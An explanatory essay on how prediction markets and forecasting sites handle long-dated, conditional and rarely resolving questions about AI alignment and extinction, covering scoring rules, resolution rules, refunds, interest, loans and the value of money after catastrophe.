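# Prediction markets on AI alignment: long-dated and conditional questions, rare resolution, and the incentive to bet honestly

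## How prediction markets pay and how questions resolve

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events. The usual contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so its price can serve as an estimate of the event's probability. People have run such markets on elections, film prizes and company sales, and more recently on artificial intelligence. Some of the AI markets are about when systems will reach a given level of ability. Others are about alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers or users intend.

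Alignment questions are poorly suited to prediction markets. An election market pays within months, and usually nobody disputes who won. A question on alignment may take decades to settle or pay only if some condition is met first, and in the worst case nobody survives to collect the payout. Whether the price on such a question is informative depends on what traders gain by betting what they believe, which in turn depends on how the market pays and who decides the answer.

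### From price to probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if some AI system passes a named exam by the end of the month, and it sells for $0.40. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% buys, because each contract, or share, is worth $0.60 to her on average. Her purchases push the price up, and she stops at $0.60, because any more shares would cost more than she expects them to pay. Someone who puts the chance at 30% sells at $0.40, because he expects each share to pay only $0.30 on average. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that either the price is about right or somebody can get rich by correcting it.

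The dilemma only bites if the market pays soon and for certain. Fees can swallow the profit from correcting a small error. A trader who sees a 10% error but fears a 15% chance that the site will fail, steal her money or rule wrongly does better to stay away. Money in a slow market could also have earned a return elsewhere, and Astral Codex Ten picks "will there be AGI in 2050?" as the sort of question where this hurts most. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and markets turn on them.)

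A further assumption is that the trader values a dollar equally whichever way the question resolves. This is harmless for a question about an exam result but plainly false for one about human extinction.

### The market maker's formula

An ordinary market needs two people who disagree to turn up at about the same time. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), the economist Robin Hanson imagines one person who knows something about an event while everyone else knows that they know nothing about it. Nobody will trade with her, so the price never reflects her knowledge. A technical alignment question that only a handful of specialists understand looks a lot like this case.

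Hanson's remedy is a market maker, a program that always offers to trade at prices set by a formula, so that a lone trader can move the price. A sponsor covers the market maker's losses. Hanson built the formula from a proper scoring rule, which pays a forecaster in such a way that she expects to earn the most by reporting the probability she actually believes. One example is the logarithmic rule, which pays a constant plus b·ln(r), where b is a positive constant and r is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred.

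Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, lets any number of people share one such rule. Whoever wants to change the current probability replaces it with her own. When the answer arrives, she receives the score of her new report minus the score of the report she replaced. If she moved the price of the true outcome from m to r, her gain is

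> b·ln(r) − b·ln(m) = b·ln(r/m)

If she lowered that price, r is smaller than m, so the logarithm is negative and she pays. The number b sets the depth of the market. With a larger b, she risks more to shift the price by a given amount and earns more if the shift was right.

The trader in the earlier example believes the probability is 60% and finds a price of 0.40. If b is 100, she can expect the following results from moving it to various new prices.

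| New price of "yes" | Gain if yes | Gain if no | Expected gain at her 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (no trade) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | +22.3 | −18.2 | +6.1 |
| 0.60 | +40.5 | −40.5 | +8.1 |
| 0.70 | +56.0 | −69.3 | +5.9 |
| 0.80 | +69.3 | −109.9 | −2.4 |

She does best by reporting 0.60, her actual belief. Exaggerating to 0.80 would win her more if the answer is yes, but it would add even more to her loss if the answer is no, and on average she would end up behind.

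The same result holds for other numbers. If the trader's belief is p, her expected gain is b·[p·ln(r/m) + (1−p)·ln((1−r)/(1−m))]. Its slope as r changes is b·(p−r)/(r(1−r)), which is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p, so her expected gain is highest only at r = p. From here on, an honest bet means a trade that moves the price towards the trader's own probability.

Under the formula, a trader who moves the price from 0.40 to 0.60 buys about 81 shares of the same yes/no contract at an average price of 0.50. She puts up 40.5 and gets back 81 if the question resolves yes, or nothing if it resolves no. The 40.5 is her collateral, the money locked up until she sells her position or the question resolves.

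A trader who disagrees only slightly with the market price can expect to earn very little, because the expected gain shrinks roughly with the square of the disagreement. If the price had been 0.50 instead of 0.40, the same honest trader's disagreement would have been half as large, and the expected gain would have been 2.0, about a quarter of 8.1. On many questions, the reward is therefore small even before any delay or refund reduces it.

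The sponsor can lose only a limited amount. Each trader in effect pays off the previous one, so the intermediate scores cancel and the sponsor's total depends only on the first and last prices. For a yes/no market that opens at 0.50, the sponsor can lose at most b·ln(2), or 69.3 when b is 100, however many people trade.

Real platforms mostly use other mechanisms. Manifold's *Maniswap* describes a market maker adapted from Uniswap, a formula for trading cryptocurrencies. On the large real-money exchanges, traders mainly fill one another's orders. The amounts differ from those in the table, but traders have the same reason to be honest, because a trader expects to gain on every share she buys below her own probability and to lose on every share she buys above it.

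All of these designs need a known answer to calculate payouts. Hanson explicitly assumes that people can someday check what happened "with little controversy". *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) starts from cases where nobody can check the answer, or where checking costs too much, such as the causal effect of a policy.

### Who decides the answer

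Resolution is the decision on how a question came out. The market then pays its bets. Platforms differ a good deal in who makes that decision and in what forecasters have at stake.

Kalshi is a real-money exchange regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and it decides outcomes itself. Each contract states its rules and data source in advance. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, a decision takes from one hour to more than twelve hours after the market closes. The board's Outcome Review Committee can also determine outcomes.

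Polymarket, where traders also stake real money, lets anyone propose the outcome of most questions by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the proposal stands. An objector must post an equal bond, which opens a second round of proposals. A second objection sends the question to a vote among holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency. A disputed question takes four to six days in all. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Alexander explains that voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to those on the winning side. Every voter therefore wants to be in the majority, and the true answer is the most obvious one for a majority to choose. This usually works, but the incentive is to agree with other voters, and on a vague question the majority can choose an answer that isn't true.

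Manifold users bet mana, a play currency they can't convert into cash. Anyone can write a question, and its creator resolves it, by personal judgement if they like. This permits questions that no exchange would list, but it also relies on the creator staying active, which is hard to count on over thirty years. If the creator is no longer active, Manifold's instructions say a moderator may resolve the question when the answer is obvious. If the criteria seem to have been met but their meaning is unclear, moderators first try to reach the creator. If they can't, three moderators must agree unanimously on an interpretation. Otherwise they cancel the market.

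Metaculus is a forecasting site, not a market. Users enter probabilities, the site's staff resolve the question, and a scoring rule turns each forecast into points. Users stake nothing, so they have no collateral locked up, but they still have to wait until 2050 to receive points for a question about 2050.

### The ways a question can end

A market can resolve to yes, no or N/A. An N/A resolution cancels the market and refunds every trader's stake. On Manifold, traders who had already sold shares at a profit also lose that profit.

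N/A matters most for conditional markets, which pay only if a stated condition is met and otherwise resolve N/A. Suppose a share in "the first AGI causes a disaster, given AGI by 2040" costs $0.30. If AGI arrives by 2040, the share pays $1 if the first AGI causes a disaster and nothing if it doesn't. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the buyer gets her $0.30 back. The price therefore estimates the chance of disaster given AGI by 2040, regardless of how likely AGI is to arrive by then.

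Hanson gets the same result without a refund. In his design, a trader bets on A given B by giving up an asset that pays $1 if B holds and A does not, in exchange for one that pays $1 if both hold. If B fails, neither asset pays, so she neither gains nor loses. Under the logarithmic rule, this bet doesn't change the market's probability for B. With three or more possible outcomes, only the logarithmic rule has that property.

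Manifold now allows only moderators and staff to resolve a market as N/A, which refunds traders, and warns creators in its FAQ not to write markets that rely on this. The creator of an ordinary conditional market therefore needs a moderator or staff member to issue the refund if the condition isn't met.

When an outcome is ambiguous, a platform may pay an amount between nothing and the full payout. A Manifold creator can resolve a question to a percentage. UMA voters can choose "Unknown / 50-50" as well as yes or no, according to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*. Under Kalshi's *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024), if missing data leave the outcome undetermined, the exchange either splits the payout between the two sides as it judges fair or postpones the contract's expiry until data become available.

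Kalshi has also settled a contract at its last price. The question was whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, would be "out of office" by a certain date. Reports of his death came out on 28 February 2026, and trading continued for a while before Kalshi halted it that day, by which time volume had reached about $21.7 million. Many traders expected the contract to resolve to yes. Breen reports in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* that Kalshi instead applied a clause in the contract's rules and paid everyone the last price before the death, then reimbursed fees and net losses. PredictIt, a smaller US site, resolved its own version to yes. On Polymarket, traders disputed whether a "consensus of credible reporting" had existed before the deadline.

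The contracts paid different amounts for the same death because their terms differed. Settling at the last price also makes a bet depend on what other traders will pay rather than on the event itself. If the last price was $0.40, a trader who had bought yes at $0.30 earned ten cents for buying before other traders raised the price, and nothing more for being right about Iran.

Finally, a question may never resolve. On Manifold, a market can close without resolving. Nobody can then bet or sell, and the stakes stay locked until somebody enters an answer or reopens trading. If no answer is in sight, Manifold advises creators to consider extending the closing date. In the same situation, UMA voters can choose "Too Early". These measures are sensible for a delay of some weeks, but none of them prevents an indefinite delay.

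### Four kinds of alignment question

Traders on the big exchanges mostly bet on topics other than AI alignment. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten counted sports as 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. He includes "Will AI be misaligned?" in a list of important questions that those exchanges don't offer, and notes that some questions on the list are long-horizon, some are conditional and some are hard to resolve. An alignment question can have all three difficulties at once, but the main one varies from question to question.

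**Dates of AI capabilities.** A long-running Metaculus question is when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly announced. To qualify, a single system must pass a list of tests. Questions like this resolve late, but they do resolve if people still accept the tests as written when the time comes. A version with a deadline is more likely to resolve, because it resolves to "no" if the deadline passes without an announcement.

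Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* gives "Will all humans die by AI?" as an example of a question "that can never be resolved". Moderators may exclude such a market from the site's rankings and stop its creator's bonuses. Adding a deadline lets the question resolve to no, but it still can't pay anyone for a correct yes. Questions about lesser disasters, which would leave survivors, can resolve either way, though a yes should be rare.

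One Manifold user, tailcalled, opened markets on whether various alignment research programmes would, in tailcalled's own opinion, have achieved something important by October 2026. One of them concerned natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will settle on the same basic concepts. Such a market can resolve on schedule because the judge only has to form an opinion. But traders are paid according to that opinion, not according to whether the research actually helps to make a powerful AI safe, which may stay unknown for decades or forever.

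**Outcomes conditional on AGI.** Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked on Manifold, "If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?" Traders buy shares in competing explanations. A trader with a well-founded opinion about the reason gets paid for it only if AGI arrives, the outcome is okay, and someone then rules on why.

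## What refunds and long waits do to an honest bet

A trader who buys shares in Yudkowsky's market puts up mana today and may wait decades for a payout or a refund. Two numbers largely determine whether an honest bet on such a question is worthwhile. The resolution probability, q, is the chance that the market ever pays according to the true answer instead of refunding stakes or staying open indefinitely. The outside return, g, is what each dollar would have earned elsewhere in the meantime.

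### The break-even prices

Suppose a trader believes the probability is p, and a "yes" share costs m. With probability q the market pays, and the share is then worth p to her on average, a gain of p − m. Otherwise she gets m back and gains nothing. Her expected gain per share is therefore q(p − m). Over the same period, her m dollars would have earned m·g elsewhere. She buys only if q(p − m) is larger than m·g, which means

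> m < qp/(q + g)

A "no" share costs 1 − m. By the same reasoning, she expects to gain q(m − p) on it and gives up (1 − m)·g by waiting, so she bets on "no" only if

> m > (qp + g)/(q + g)

Between these two prices she thinks the market is wrong and does nothing about it.

A trader who believes the probability is 60% can bet in a market that ends in five years or buy a bond that yields 4% a year. Over five years, the bond returns 21.7% (g = 0.217). If the market is sure to pay out, she won't trade at any price between 0.49 and 0.67. If it has only a one-in-ten chance of paying out, the range widens to 0.19–0.87. The table gives this no-trade range for other waits and values of q, still at 4% a year.

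| Years until the market ends | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.56 to 0.63 | 0.43 to 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.49 to 0.67 | 0.42 to 0.72 | 0.19 to 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.27 to 0.82 | 0.18 to 0.88 | 0.05 to 0.97 |

If traders must wait twenty years and the bet has a one-in-ten chance of being settled rather than refunded, the market price could be almost anything, even when they all believe the probability is 60%.

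Delay and refunds make each other worse. Both formulas depend only on the ratio g/q, so cutting q, the chance that the market resolves without a refund, to a tenth has the same effect as multiplying g, the cost of waiting, by ten. At 4% a year, a five-year market with a one-in-ten chance of resolving is as unattractive as one that is certain to resolve in 29 years.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives nearly the same example for a market that is certain to pay out. A trader thinks the probability is 0.60 and sees a price of 0.50. She expects to make ten cents a share whether the market resolves tomorrow or in five years, but over five years a 4% bond would earn her slightly more on the same fifty cents, with far less risk.

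The formulas assume that the trader doesn't mind risk, pays no fees, earns no interest from the platform, holds her shares until the market ends, and gets any refund only then. A trader who dislikes risk will have a wider no-trade range, because she can lose her whole stake in the market but not in the bond. A market that stays open forever is worse for her than one that refunds, because she never gets her stake back.

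If the one-in-ten market refunds traders after one year instead of five, the no-trade range shrinks from 0.19–0.87 to about 0.37–0.76. People who write conditional markets should therefore prefer conditions that can fail early. "Given AGI by 2040" is a bad condition in this respect. Although it can be met in any year, it can fail only when the deadline passes, so everyone who gets a refund has waited the full term.

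### Unlikely events look too likely

The range of prices at which a trader won't bet is lopsided. When a "yes" share trades at $0.05, buying one ties up five cents, while buying the matching "no" share ties up ninety-five, so waiting costs the sceptic nineteen times as much per share. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance, on a market sure to pay in five years, won't bet against it until the "yes" price passes $0.22.

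In the earlier example, a share in "the first AGI causes a disaster, given AGI by 2040" costs $0.30. The figures here assume that everyone puts the chance of AGI by then at 80%, that the market pays nothing before the deadline fourteen years away, and that a dollar is worth the same after a disaster as before. A pessimist who puts the chance of disaster given AGI at 60% expects to gain 24 cents a share and gives up the 22 cents his money would have earned elsewhere, so he buys. A sceptic who puts it at 10% expects to gain 16 cents by betting on "no", but she has to tie up 70 cents that would have earned 51 cents elsewhere. She stays out unless the price passes $0.53. Only the pessimist trades, so the price rises, even though his estimate is 30 points above it and hers is 20 points below.

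As Maresca explains, Antweiler worked out this asymmetry in 2012 and concluded that long waits push prices towards 50%. Page and Clemen (2013) found some evidence of this in more than 500,000 transactions across 1,787 markets on Intrade, a real-money site. Prices were fairly well calibrated close to expiry, but further out they were too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. With more than 100 days to go, the bias was between 4.7 and 10.9 percentage points at prices of 0.20 and 0.80.

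Real markets can't easily show how much of this comes from the cost of waiting, because traders also know less about more distant events. Maresca tried to isolate the effect in a simulation. Ten traders, all played by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, bought and sold contracts on an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. Each trader saw 200 random draws made with that probability, which gave it a good but imperfect estimate. The event resolved after four days in some sessions and after two years in others. Over the two years, a trader could have earned 8% elsewhere without risk, or an expected 20% by taking risk. Traders had the same information about the event in both cases.

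The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points to the average pricing error, while Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model had predicted about 6. This doesn't contradict the break-even formulas, which show when nobody has a reason to correct a price, not whether the price will be wrong. Maresca's traders all had decent evidence about the same number, so few of them had any reason to push the price to an unreasonable level. Maresca had also dropped the most cautious traders after pilot runs because they rarely bought anything, and every market in the simulation paid out. The result is mildly reassuring about two-year questions with well-informed traders, but I would not extend it to a twenty-year question that may never resolve.

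### Honesty still pays best, but it pays little

Rare resolution doesn't reward lying as long as the trader's report has no effect on q. (Where people use the price to decide whether the condition comes about, her report does affect q, and the argument fails.) Under the logarithmic rule, her expected gain is q times what it would be in a market sure to pay. Multiplying the expected gain from every report by the same number doesn't change which report earns the most, so her true probability is still the best report, but it earns less. With b = 100, moving the price from 0.40 to an honest 0.60 has an expected gain of 8.1 in a market sure to pay and 0.8 when q = 0.1.

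The cost of research doesn't shrink along with the reward. Suppose studying the question would cost the trader 5 and give her an expected profit of 8.1 from disagreeing with the price if the market were sure to pay out. The study is then worth doing only if q, the chance that the market pays out, is above 0.62. Below that, she can still report her belief honestly, but it will be the belief she already held without doing the research.

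A trader who has to lock up money as collateral stops buying before the price reaches her own probability. Suppose she believes 0.60 and the price is 0.40, on a five-year market with no chance of a refund. Moving the price to 0.60 ties up 40.5, which would have earned 8.8 in bonds, more than the 8.1 she expects to win. Her best choice is to stop at 0.49, where she expects to finish about 2.2 ahead of bonds. The bet is still honest in the sense used here, since it moves the price towards what she believes, but a reader who takes 0.49 as her probability will be eleven points too low.

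### A false price gets cheaper too

Suppose someone wants the price to look high, perhaps to make a research programme seem promising. The true probability and the price are both 0.6, and he pushes the price to 0.9. With b = 100, he wins 40.5 if the answer is yes and loses 138.6 if it is no, so he expects to lose about 31 if the market is certain to pay. If it pays with probability q = 0.1, he expects to lose about 3.

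The position also ties up 138.6 for five years without interest, which costs him another 30. His total cost falls from 61 to 33 when q drops from 1 to 0.1, so the discount on slow markets is smaller than it first looks. On a conditional market that ends within weeks, waiting costs almost nothing and he gets the full discount.

By moving the price back, other traders can expect to gain whatever he expects to lose. If that gain is only 3, few will bother. On the five-year market with q = 0.1, a trader who knows the true probability is 0.6 has no reason to trade at a price of 0.87.

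*How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage*, a LessWrong post, describes an example from 2024. Before Kamala Harris chose her running mate, Manifold users bet on whether she would win the presidency with each possible choice, and well-known commentators cited the prices. But Manifold kept its trading fees when a market resolved N/A, so traders couldn't profit from betting on the market for a candidate Harris was clearly not going to pick, whatever they knew.

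Somebody had pushed the market on Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, down to 38%. The post's author spent 140 mana, worth at most 20 US cents, to bring it up to 44%, which was Harris's overall chance at the time. The author expected to lose about 3 mana and get the rest back when the market was cancelled. While the bet was still holding up the price, Manifold's politics newsletter gave Whitmer four paragraphs and cited the market as evidence that she deserved consideration.

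The author says the trade was honest and made partly out of annoyance at an implausible number. A Whitmer supporter could have gotten the same four paragraphs for the same half a cent, and the newsletter's readers would have had no way to tell. The author concluded that conditional prediction markets "should almost never be taken seriously" and that people should cite only the most liquid markets of any kind.

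The fee of three mana out of 140, about 2%, did more harm than its size suggests. In the break-even formulas, a fee adds to g, so a 2% fee on a market with a one-in-ten chance of paying out deters an honest trader about as much as a five-year wait on a market sure to pay out. For Whitmer, q was close to zero, so no pricing error was large enough to cover the fee.

One commenter objected that the post's title was overstated because the evidence came from a play-money site. That is a fair defence of real-money election markets, but not of unlikely conditionals, because a professional trader has even less reason to pay fees in dollars on a bet that will almost certainly be cancelled. An alignment market conditional on an improbable policy or type of AI has the same problem as the Whitmer conditional, usually with a longer wait.

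### Paying traders to wait

The obvious remedy for delay is to pay interest on money in open positions. If the interest matches what the trader could earn elsewhere, waiting costs her nothing and the no-trade range disappears, even at q = 0.1. She then buys at any price below p. But interest doesn't increase her expected profit from the bet itself. If she believes the probability is 0.60, the price is 0.50 and q is 0.1, she still expects to earn only one cent a share.

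Kalshi introduced interest on both cash and open positions in October 2024, at 4.05% a year. Its current terms offer 3.50% to eligible US users with an average monthly balance of at least $250, and Kalshi can change the rate at any time. The broker Interactive Brokers advertises 3.13% on forecast contracts. With Kalshi's current rate and an outside return of 4%, the trader who puts the probability at 60% has a five-year no-trade range of roughly 0.58 to 0.61 if the market is certain to pay. If the chance of payment is only 10% (q = 0.1), the same gap of half a percentage point a year produces a much wider range, roughly 0.47 to 0.69.

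That assumes she would otherwise have bought bonds. If she would have bought a share index expected to return 10% a year, Kalshi's interest still leaves her a range of about 0.42 to 0.72 on a market sure to pay. Platforms also calculate interest on what a position is currently worth, not on what the trader paid. In Maresca's example, a trader who buys 1,000 contracts at $0.50 earns interest on only $250 after the price drops to $0.25, although she gave up the use of $500.

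Polymarket pays a 4.00% "holding reward", which it says is meant to keep long-term prices accurate. It funds the reward from its own treasury and can change or limit it. Only listed markets qualify, and as of March 2026 the list included markets on elections, the departure of national leaders and a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, but none on AI.

Manifold tried paying 5% annual interest on money held in markets, then stopped. According to Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), users created more fake markets to collect the interest than the company had expected. Any site that pays interest and lets anyone write a question runs this risk, because users can put their money in a market that nobody needs. Kalshi approves its own contracts, so it has less of this problem.

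In Maresca's simulation, interest removed about 83% of the pricing error that the two-year wait had added. Traders put 62% of their wealth into the market, up from 17% without interest, compared with 75% in the four-day version. These figures are close to a best case, because the simulated interest matched the risk-free rate exactly and every market paid.

A platform could instead hold the collateral in shares or bonds. Both sides would stake units of an index fund and the winner would collect them, so nobody would miss out on the fund's growth. But the fund's value may depend on the answer. Suppose a contract pays one unit of a share index if AGI arrives by 2040, and the index will be worth twice as much if it does. A trader who puts the chance at 30% would pay up to 0.46 units, because the units she wins would be worth twice as much as the units she loses, and 0.3 × 2 divided by (0.3 ×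 2 + 0.7 × 1) is 0.46. That price would overstate her belief by 16 percentage points. Bonds might distort the price less, but they also earn less, so they would make up for less of the delay.

Loans also help, by letting a trader reuse part of her stake before the market ends. Manifold lends mana at 0.03% a day, or 11.6% a year if the debt compounds. The interest is small on a bet that resolves next week. Over five years, though, the debt would grow by 73%, so a trader who financed the whole bet with a loan would have a wider no-trade range than one who gave up a 4% return on a bond.

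Manifold also offers free daily loans, which reduce what a bettor gives up by waiting. But it caps a user's total loans at her net worth and her loans on any one market at 5% of it. Once she nears the total cap, borrowing against a 2050 question leaves her less to borrow against one that resolves next month. A user called Irigi made this point under Manifold's announcement and predicted that people would move to short-term markets. Another user, AnonUser, reported raising the smallest mispricing worth betting on from 1.8% to 4% while free loans were unavailable. This is one person's account, but it matches the wider no-trade range that the formulas predict.

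*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that interest compensates traders for waiting better than loans do. A loan always covers less than the bet cost and arrives later, so some of the cost of waiting remains, whereas interest can cover all of it. Expensive loans can also make existing prices less accurate. *A tool to find your underperforming Manifold positions and free up capital* (2026) advises traders who need mana to sell, before borrowing, any position whose best possible return is below the loan rate. A correct "yes" at 0.95 with three years left is such a position, and selling it pushes the price away from the truth.

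Some platforms also avoid locking up money that a trader can't lose. If she bets "no" on two candidates for the same post, at least one of the bets must win. In Kalshi's example, the two bets cost $1.30, but the exchange locks up only the $0.30 she could lose. Over five years at 4%, that cuts her cost of waiting from 28 cents to under 7. This would suit questions such as "in which year will AGI arrive?", where a trader may want to bet against several years at once.

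### Larger stakes for rarer payment

If a market pays only one time in ten, a sponsor could multiply the payments by ten. In the logarithmic market maker, this means raising b from 100 to 1,000. The expected reward for moving the price from 0.40 to 0.60 then returns to 8.1, and the expected cost of pushing it from a correct 0.60 to 0.90 returns to 31. The sponsor's largest possible loss rises from 69 to 693, but the sponsor risks it only one time in ten.

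Traders have to supply ten times the collateral too. The honest trade now ties up 405 instead of 40.5, which over five years at 4% costs 88 in lost returns, for an expected gain of 8.1. The break-even formulas don't depend on b, so larger stakes don't change the no-trade range. Larger stakes work for short conditional markets, or for prizes where forecasters put up nothing. The sponsor also needs a decent estimate of q. If he estimates 0.1 and the true value is 0.02, he has restored only a fifth of the reward.

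Hanson's version of the conditional bet, which has no refund, ties up less money. A trader who wants to bet on A given B first buys assets that pay $1 if B holds. If B has a one-in-ten chance, these cost ten cents each. She then swaps 0.40 of them for one asset that pays $1 if both A and B hold. She has spent four cents, whereas the refund version would have tied up forty.

If she believes A has a 60% chance given B, the new asset is worth six cents to her, so she expects to gain two cents, the same as with the refund. Waiting five years now costs her 0.9 cents instead of 8.7, so the bet is worth making. In general, her gain and her cost of waiting both shrink by the factor q, so q cancels out and the no-trade range goes back to 0.49–0.67. But she now loses her four cents whenever B fails, and she needs a working market in B, with someone willing to sell to her at a reasonable price. Such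 a market is quite plausible for "AGI by 2040", but not for a condition that nobody else cares about.

### Selling before the answer arrives

A trader who can sell her shares doesn't have to wait for the question to resolve. Suppose she buys at 0.40 because she expects new experimental results to persuade other traders within six months that she is right. Waiting that long costs her less than a cent a share, so she comes out ahead even if the price rises only to 0.42. On most platforms, she keeps her profit even if the question never resolves. This is probably the main reason anyone trades on questions about 2050.

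But she is now betting on what other traders will think. If she expects a bad paper to fool them, she should buy even when she believes the price is too high, which isn't an honest bet. She also needs other people to trade. With a market maker, if nobody else has traded by the time she sells, her sale takes the price back to 0.40 and she only recovers what she paid. On Manifold's conditional markets, an N/A resolution also cancels earlier profits, which removes much of the attraction of trading this way.

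The chance to trade again can make it profitable to keep quiet. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty when a forecaster ignores the later effects of her report, but Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, shows how this can fail when she looks ahead. In the example, an expert gets a clue about a number on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, the expert gets another on Tuesday, and the number is revealed on Wednesday. Each clue is equally likely to be too high or too low, always by the same unknown amount, so anyone who has seen one high clue and one low clue can work out the number exactly.

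If the expert reveals her clue on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that the public will know the answer on Monday and she will have nothing to add. If she says nothing, she has a 75% chance of being able to announce the exact answer on Tuesday. Under the logarithmic rule, she does better by waiting.

Such cases also arise outside toy examples. When two forecasters' information follows a normal distribution, Ban finds that the logarithmic rule rewards prompt honesty only if their information isn't too strongly correlated. The quadratic rule, another common proper scoring rule, never rewards it for someone who forecasts more than once. Ban proposes discounting scores by the time of the forecast, so that the same information earns less if it comes later. This restores prompt honesty unless the forecasters' information is perfectly correlated. The discount is easier to apply to a company's quarterly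 earnings than to alignment, because a discount steep enough to matter within a month would, if it continued at the same rate, leave almost no reward for information learned in the twentieth year.

### Forecasting without a stake

Metaculus users stake nothing, so they don't have a no-trade range. Someone who believes 60% can enter 60%, even on a question about the year 2100. In the discussion of the Whitmer post, one commenter argued that this makes unlikely conditionals more trustworthy on Metaculus than on a market. Questions that resolve in a hundred years, or only if something bizarre happens, barely affect a user's score. The commenter claimed that people therefore have no incentive to shift their answers and nearly always enter what they really believe.

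Another user objected that Metaculus can have the same kind of problem as a market, because the reward for accuracy is weak on such questions and some people may want to make a particular view look like the Metaculus consensus. The first user attributed the sincerity to the site's culture, which they thought tends to override other incentives, and the objector agreed that it can. Neither offered data beyond their experience of the site, but the claim is plausible for questions that nobody has a motive to distort. It is less plausible for a question on whether a particular company's safety plan will work, because a user who wants a higher number can enter one and lose nothing.

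Sincere forecasts can also be careless. On a question that will resolve in 2100, a user who studies the evidence for a week will probably earn the same points in her lifetime as one who types in a number after a minute.

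## Why markets cannot price human extinction directly

The calculations so far have assumed that a dollar is worth the same however a question resolves, which is wrong for human extinction. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* reports that before the first atomic test, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues a wager on whether the blast would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. A colleague who correctly bet on the whole world could not have collected his winnings, even with lower fees and a quicker payout, because everyone would have been dead.

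### What a dollar is worth afterwards

Suppose a "yes" share costs m and pays $1 if a bad outcome happens. Let v be what a dollar is worth in the bad world for each 1 it is worth in the good world. A trader who gives the bad outcome probability p gains 1 − m dollars if it happens, which are worth v(1 − m) to her, and loses m if it doesn't. She breaks even when p·v·(1 − m) = (1 − p)·m, so if she is indifferent to risk, the share is worth

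> m = pv/(pv + 1 − p)

Suppose a trader thinks the disaster has a 30% chance of happening, and that a dollar would keep a tenth of its value if it did. She will pay at most 0.03/0.73, or about 4 cents, for a contract that pays $1 if the disaster happens. At any higher price, she does better to bet on "no". If every trader shared her beliefs, the market would therefore settle at about 4%, even though they all believed 30%. If money would be worth nothing after the disaster, she will pay nothing for the contract, even if she is 99% sure the disaster will happen.

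| Trader's probability | v = 3 | v = 1 | v = 0.1 | v = 0.01 | v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 30% | 56% | 30% | 4.1% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 60% | 82% | 60% | 13% | 1.5% | 0 |
| 90% | 96% | 90% | 47% | 8.3% | 0 |

Nobody knows v, so a reader can't work backwards from the price to the belief. Small differences in v change the implied belief a lot. A price of 4% fits a belief of 4% if v is 1, 30% if v is 0.1 and about 80% if v is 0.01.

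The table includes v = 3 because money can also be worth more in a bad world. After a disaster that leaves people poor but the shops open, an extra dollar buys something they badly need. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten bet on Donald Trump to win in 2024 for a similar reason, expecting his victory to make the world worse and wanting some compensation. The price in a market on a moderate AI disaster could therefore be too high, even though the price in a market on extinction is too low.

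The distortion also affects questions that never mention extinction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that when two assets pay on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors believe about worlds where money still has value. Suppose everyone gives AGI by 2040 a 50% chance, and thinks that half the time it would kill everyone before the market paid. Traders ignore the 25% of futures in which they are dead. AGI arrives in a third of the remaining futures, so the price is 33%.

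### A future too rich for the bet to matter

Great wealth, like extinction, can make a bet's payout worth little to the winner. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. Nine years of 30% growth would make people about ten times richer, so v would be roughly 0.1. A trader who gave such a boom a 30% chance would again pay about 4 cents for a share that paid out at the end of it. If AI removed scarcity altogether, v would be zero.

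Abundance is a less clear case than extinction. In Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), Nicholas Decker points out that growth also brings better goods. If a future dollar can buy a treatment that isn't available today at any price, people may want more dollars in the future, and v could be above 1.

Bettors can limit the problem by betting on an early sign of the boom. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 that US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) lists the terms. At those odds, MacAskill's side needs a 20% chance of winning to break even. A single year of 15% growth makes people only moderately richer, so if the losers pay promptly, allowing for v, the value of a dollar won relative to a dollar lost,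 raises the threshold to about 22%. If the bet paid only after incomes had risen tenfold, the threshold would be 71%.

The economist Bryan Caplan has a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that runs to the end of 2044. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan explains that Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI changes the world economy dramatically, for better or worse. A boom would probably make the $5,000 worth less to Karnofsky and a collapse might make it worth more, so no single value of v can correct the odds.

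### What the Manifold prices mean

On 12 June 2026, the price of James Dillard's Manifold market "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100" was 14%, and 814 people had traded on it. If a payout after extinction is worth nothing to traders, "yes" shares are worthless and their price should be zero.

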